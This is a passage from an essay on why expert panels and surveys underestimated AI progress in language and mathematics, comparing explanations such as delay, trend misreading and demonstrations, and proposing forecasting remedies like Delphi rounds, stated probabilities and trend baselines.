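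Delay matters most when something important happens between drafting and publication, as when OpenAI announced o3 just after the 2025 International AI Safety Report was written. Delay does little to excuse the 2021 AI100 panel, which already knew about GPT-3 and scaling. A one-year delay also can't explain a forecast that is wrong by decades.

### Systems that outsiders haven't seen

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months, people outside the company and its partners had to base their forecasts on weaker models. If such delays explain why forecasters expect progress to be too slow, people inside AI companies should be more accurate than outsiders, whose forecasts should be late by about the length of the delay.

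The first prediction seems to hold for 2025 and 2026. In Todd's review, the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, while everyone else expected slower progress than occurred. But company leaders have an interest in promising rapid progress, and that bias may partly explain why their forecasts were more accurate. Car executives made some of the worst forecasts in the field even though they had seen their own unreleased prototypes.

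The second prediction fails for the largest errors. A delay of seven months can't explain why the researchers surveyed in December 2024 were wrong by decades about mathematics. The most important evidence in 2021, GPT-3 and the research on scaling, was already public.

### Misreading trends

People often extend a trend in a straight line when a curve would fit better. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 5% to 20% in a year. A straight line adds another 15 points and gives 35% the next year. But scores near the bottom or top of a scale tend to move slowly and those in the middle quickly, so it can be better to work with log-odds:

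ln(p / (1 − p))

If 5% of answers are correct, the odds of a correct answer are 1 to 19. At 20% they are 1 to 4, which is 4.75 times as high. If the log-odds grow by the same amount the next year, the odds are multiplied by 4.75 again and become 19 to 16, or 54%. A year later, constant growth in log-odds gives 85%, while a straight line through the first two scores gives 50%.

Psychologists have long known that people underestimate exponential growth. When Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue rapidly rising series of numbers by intuition, their answers were far too low (*Misperception of Exponential Growth*, 1975). Todd admitted to making a similar mistake with benchmark scores.

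The table shows both methods applied to scores from the tournaments and surveys described earlier. Each forecast uses the two earlier scores and assumes the next period is as long as the last, which is only roughly true.

| Benchmark | Earlier scores | Straight line | Constant growth in log-odds | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44%, then 68% | 92% | 85% | 86% |
| MATH | 6.9%, then 50.3% | 94% | 93% | 70% |
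| FrontierMath, starting before o3 | 2%, then 40.7% | 79% | 96% | 94% |
| FrontierMath, starting with o3 | 24%, then 40.7% | 57% | 60% | 94% |

The log-odds method did well on MMLU and on one version of FrontierMath. Both methods were much too high on MATH. The two FrontierMath rows differ widely because of their starting points. A forecast made just before the announcement would have been 96%, and one made just after it would have been 60%.

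The table also suggests that the common error was to expect progress to slow down soon, rather than to extend past trends in a straight line. In July 2022, the median forecast on Hypermind was that the MMLU score would reach 72.5% within a year. The score had just risen by 24 points, so the forecasters expected less than a fifth of that gain to repeat. A straight line would have been much closer to the result. Todd's habit of choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the new one was a milder form of the same error. The 2021 panel also gave several reasons to expect a slowdown.

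Extending a curve is also risky without some idea of why the trend exists and what might end it. Schmidt recalls that some researchers wrongly predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s by extending an exponential curve with no physical reason behind it. In the AI Digest survey, some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores higher than the tasks seem to allow. Others expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to approach 90% because scores usually climb quickly in the middle of the range, but they reached only 80.9%.

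### Demonstrations and deployment

Judging by demonstrations may explain the 2016 panel's excessive optimism about cars better than the causes above do. A demonstration shows that a machine can do something under chosen conditions, but a product has to work nearly every time, including in situations its designers never saw. People who judge by demonstrations are therefore likely to be too optimistic where failures are dangerous or expensive, which is mostly in the physical world.

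Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated the size of this gap in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents' worth of deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car causes deaths at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without causing any is

e^(−rn).

At the human rate, the chance of driving without a death falls to 5% after about 275 million miles. A company would need to drive that many miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. RAND published the study a few months before the first AI100 report, in which the panel cited Google's 1.5 million miles, about half of one percent of that distance, as a sign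 of progress. Companies can also learn from minor crashes and simulations, so they don't have to wait for the full 275 million miles, but by this calculation a good demonstration proved little about safety.

The researchers who answered Grace's 2016 survey also expected several robot tasks too early and most language tasks too late, and the older technology forecasts were less accurate about machines with physical effects. But the 2016 panel was rightly cautious about home robots, perhaps because one member, Rodney Brooks, had experience selling them.

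The 2021 panel noted the disappointment over cars, which may also have helped lead it to expect too little of language models. The panel could naturally have applied the same lesson to them, even though a chatbot that is sometimes wrong can still be useful to millions of people. No one has shown that the panel reasoned this way.

### Which explanations survive

Most people who never had to agree on a text were also wrong about language and mathematics, so consensus drafting cannot be the whole cause of the panels' errors.

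| Group | Had to agree on a text | Publicly tied to the forecast | Access to unreleased systems | Language and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 AI100 panel | Yes | Yes | Little | Too slow |
| Researchers in Grace's surveys | No | No | Some of them | Too slow |
| Superforecasters in 2022 | No | Mostly no | Little | Too slow |
| AI Digest respondents, for 2025 | No | Some of them | Little | Close on most benchmarks |
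| AI company leaders, 2025–26 | No | Yes | Yes | Slightly too optimistic |

The anonymous researchers had no public reputation to protect and the tournament participants had a reason to be accurate, yet both groups underestimated progress. Fear of ridicule is therefore not the whole cause either, although scientists may be so used to caution that they practise it even in private. The AI Digest respondents came close even though few of them had inside information, which suggests that outsiders could do well from public information if they took recent progress seriously. The comparison with 2021 is not entirely fair, because these respondents were forecasting only a year ahead, after ChatGPT had already changed many people's expectations.

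Misreading trends is thus the best explanation for the errors about language and mathematics, and the misreading probably came from what researchers believed about intelligence. The 2016 panel thought each application needed years of separate work, and the 2021 panel thought language models lacked something basic. Todd expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. People with such beliefs have good reason to expect a trend to stop, whether they write alone or in a committee. Schmidt gives a parallel from atmospheric science. Scientists knew the relevant chemistry in theory, but nobody predicted the Antarctic ozone hole because they did not think the chemistry important enough to include in their predictions. The 2021 panel treated the scaling laws in much the same way.

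The other explanations account for less. What panels were asked to cover explains some of the omissions, especially hacking. Slow drafting and secret systems can each make a forecast some months late. Demonstrations remain the best explanation for the optimism about self-driving cars, though this explanation relies heavily on one technology.

Having to agree on wording may still make a panel's forecasts less accurate. In the 2022 tournament, discussion alone moved the experts further from the truth about AI spending, so a committee that also has to agree on a text could easily end up even further off. But a comparison of panels and surveys on six topics is much too small to measure the effect.

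### Remedies with evidence

Panel members can write down their own estimates before anyone speaks. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see other people's answers. Those students' answers became more alike, but the group became no more accurate. Members can still discuss their estimates. In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies of the Delphi method, in which people answer privately over several rounds. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. They were also more accurate than the plain average of first answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two. A panel could collect private estimates before and after its discussions and publish both rounds.

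Panels can also publish probabilities, as some government analysts already do for internal use. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them well calibrated, if slightly underconfident. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to a few broad categories, like those that analysts express in words. The rounding reduced accuracy, most of all for the best forecasters.

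A panel that can't agree could record who disagrees and why. The American intelligence agencies did this in their October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that it did not find the case compelling, and it was right. The dissent did not stop the government from going to war. The United Nations panel on AI, which already has to document disagreements, could also count how many members hold each view.

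AI100's standing questions were meant to make reports comparable, but nobody can score an answer to "What are the most pressing dangers of AI?" A panel could add ten or twenty numerical questions, repeat them in every report and agree beforehand on how to settle them. It could also answer them more often than every five years. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) found that people who revised their forecasts often and by small amounts were more accurate than those who made rare, large changes. This may be partly because careful people revise more, so making others revise often might help less. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence plans to update its report through the year and publish short briefs on new developments, which would at least shorten the delay in covering them.

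Statistical pooling would keep the minority's numbers in the result, but the choice of method matters. For the 12 members in the example, the median is 10%, the mean is 22.5%, and an average of the log-odds gives about 18%. Some researchers also push the pooled figure away from 50%, reasoning that each person has only part of the evidence. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014) showed that this improved forecasts of world politics. It could do harm here, because squaring the odds, a standard way to make a forecast more extreme, would lower the panel's mean from 22.5% to about 8%. That is below the median, so the three worried members would have even less influence than if the panel reported the median.

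Pooling also does little about mistakes that everyone shares. If n forecasts have equally large errors and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of their average, as a share of one person's, is

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n.

Averaging the forecasts of 12 people whose errors are independent reduces the variance of the error to 8% of one person's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 54%, and with a thousand people it would still be 50%. A large survey of AI researchers can therefore be almost as wrong as a small panel when most of them believe the same thing about deep learning.

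A simple forecast that extends past trends is a useful check on such shared beliefs because it doesn't depend on anyone's theory of intelligence. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all forecasts did no better than this kind of trend forecast. A panel could print a trend forecast beside its own for each numerical question. If the two differed, the members would have to explain what they expected to change and when, and later panels could check whether it had.
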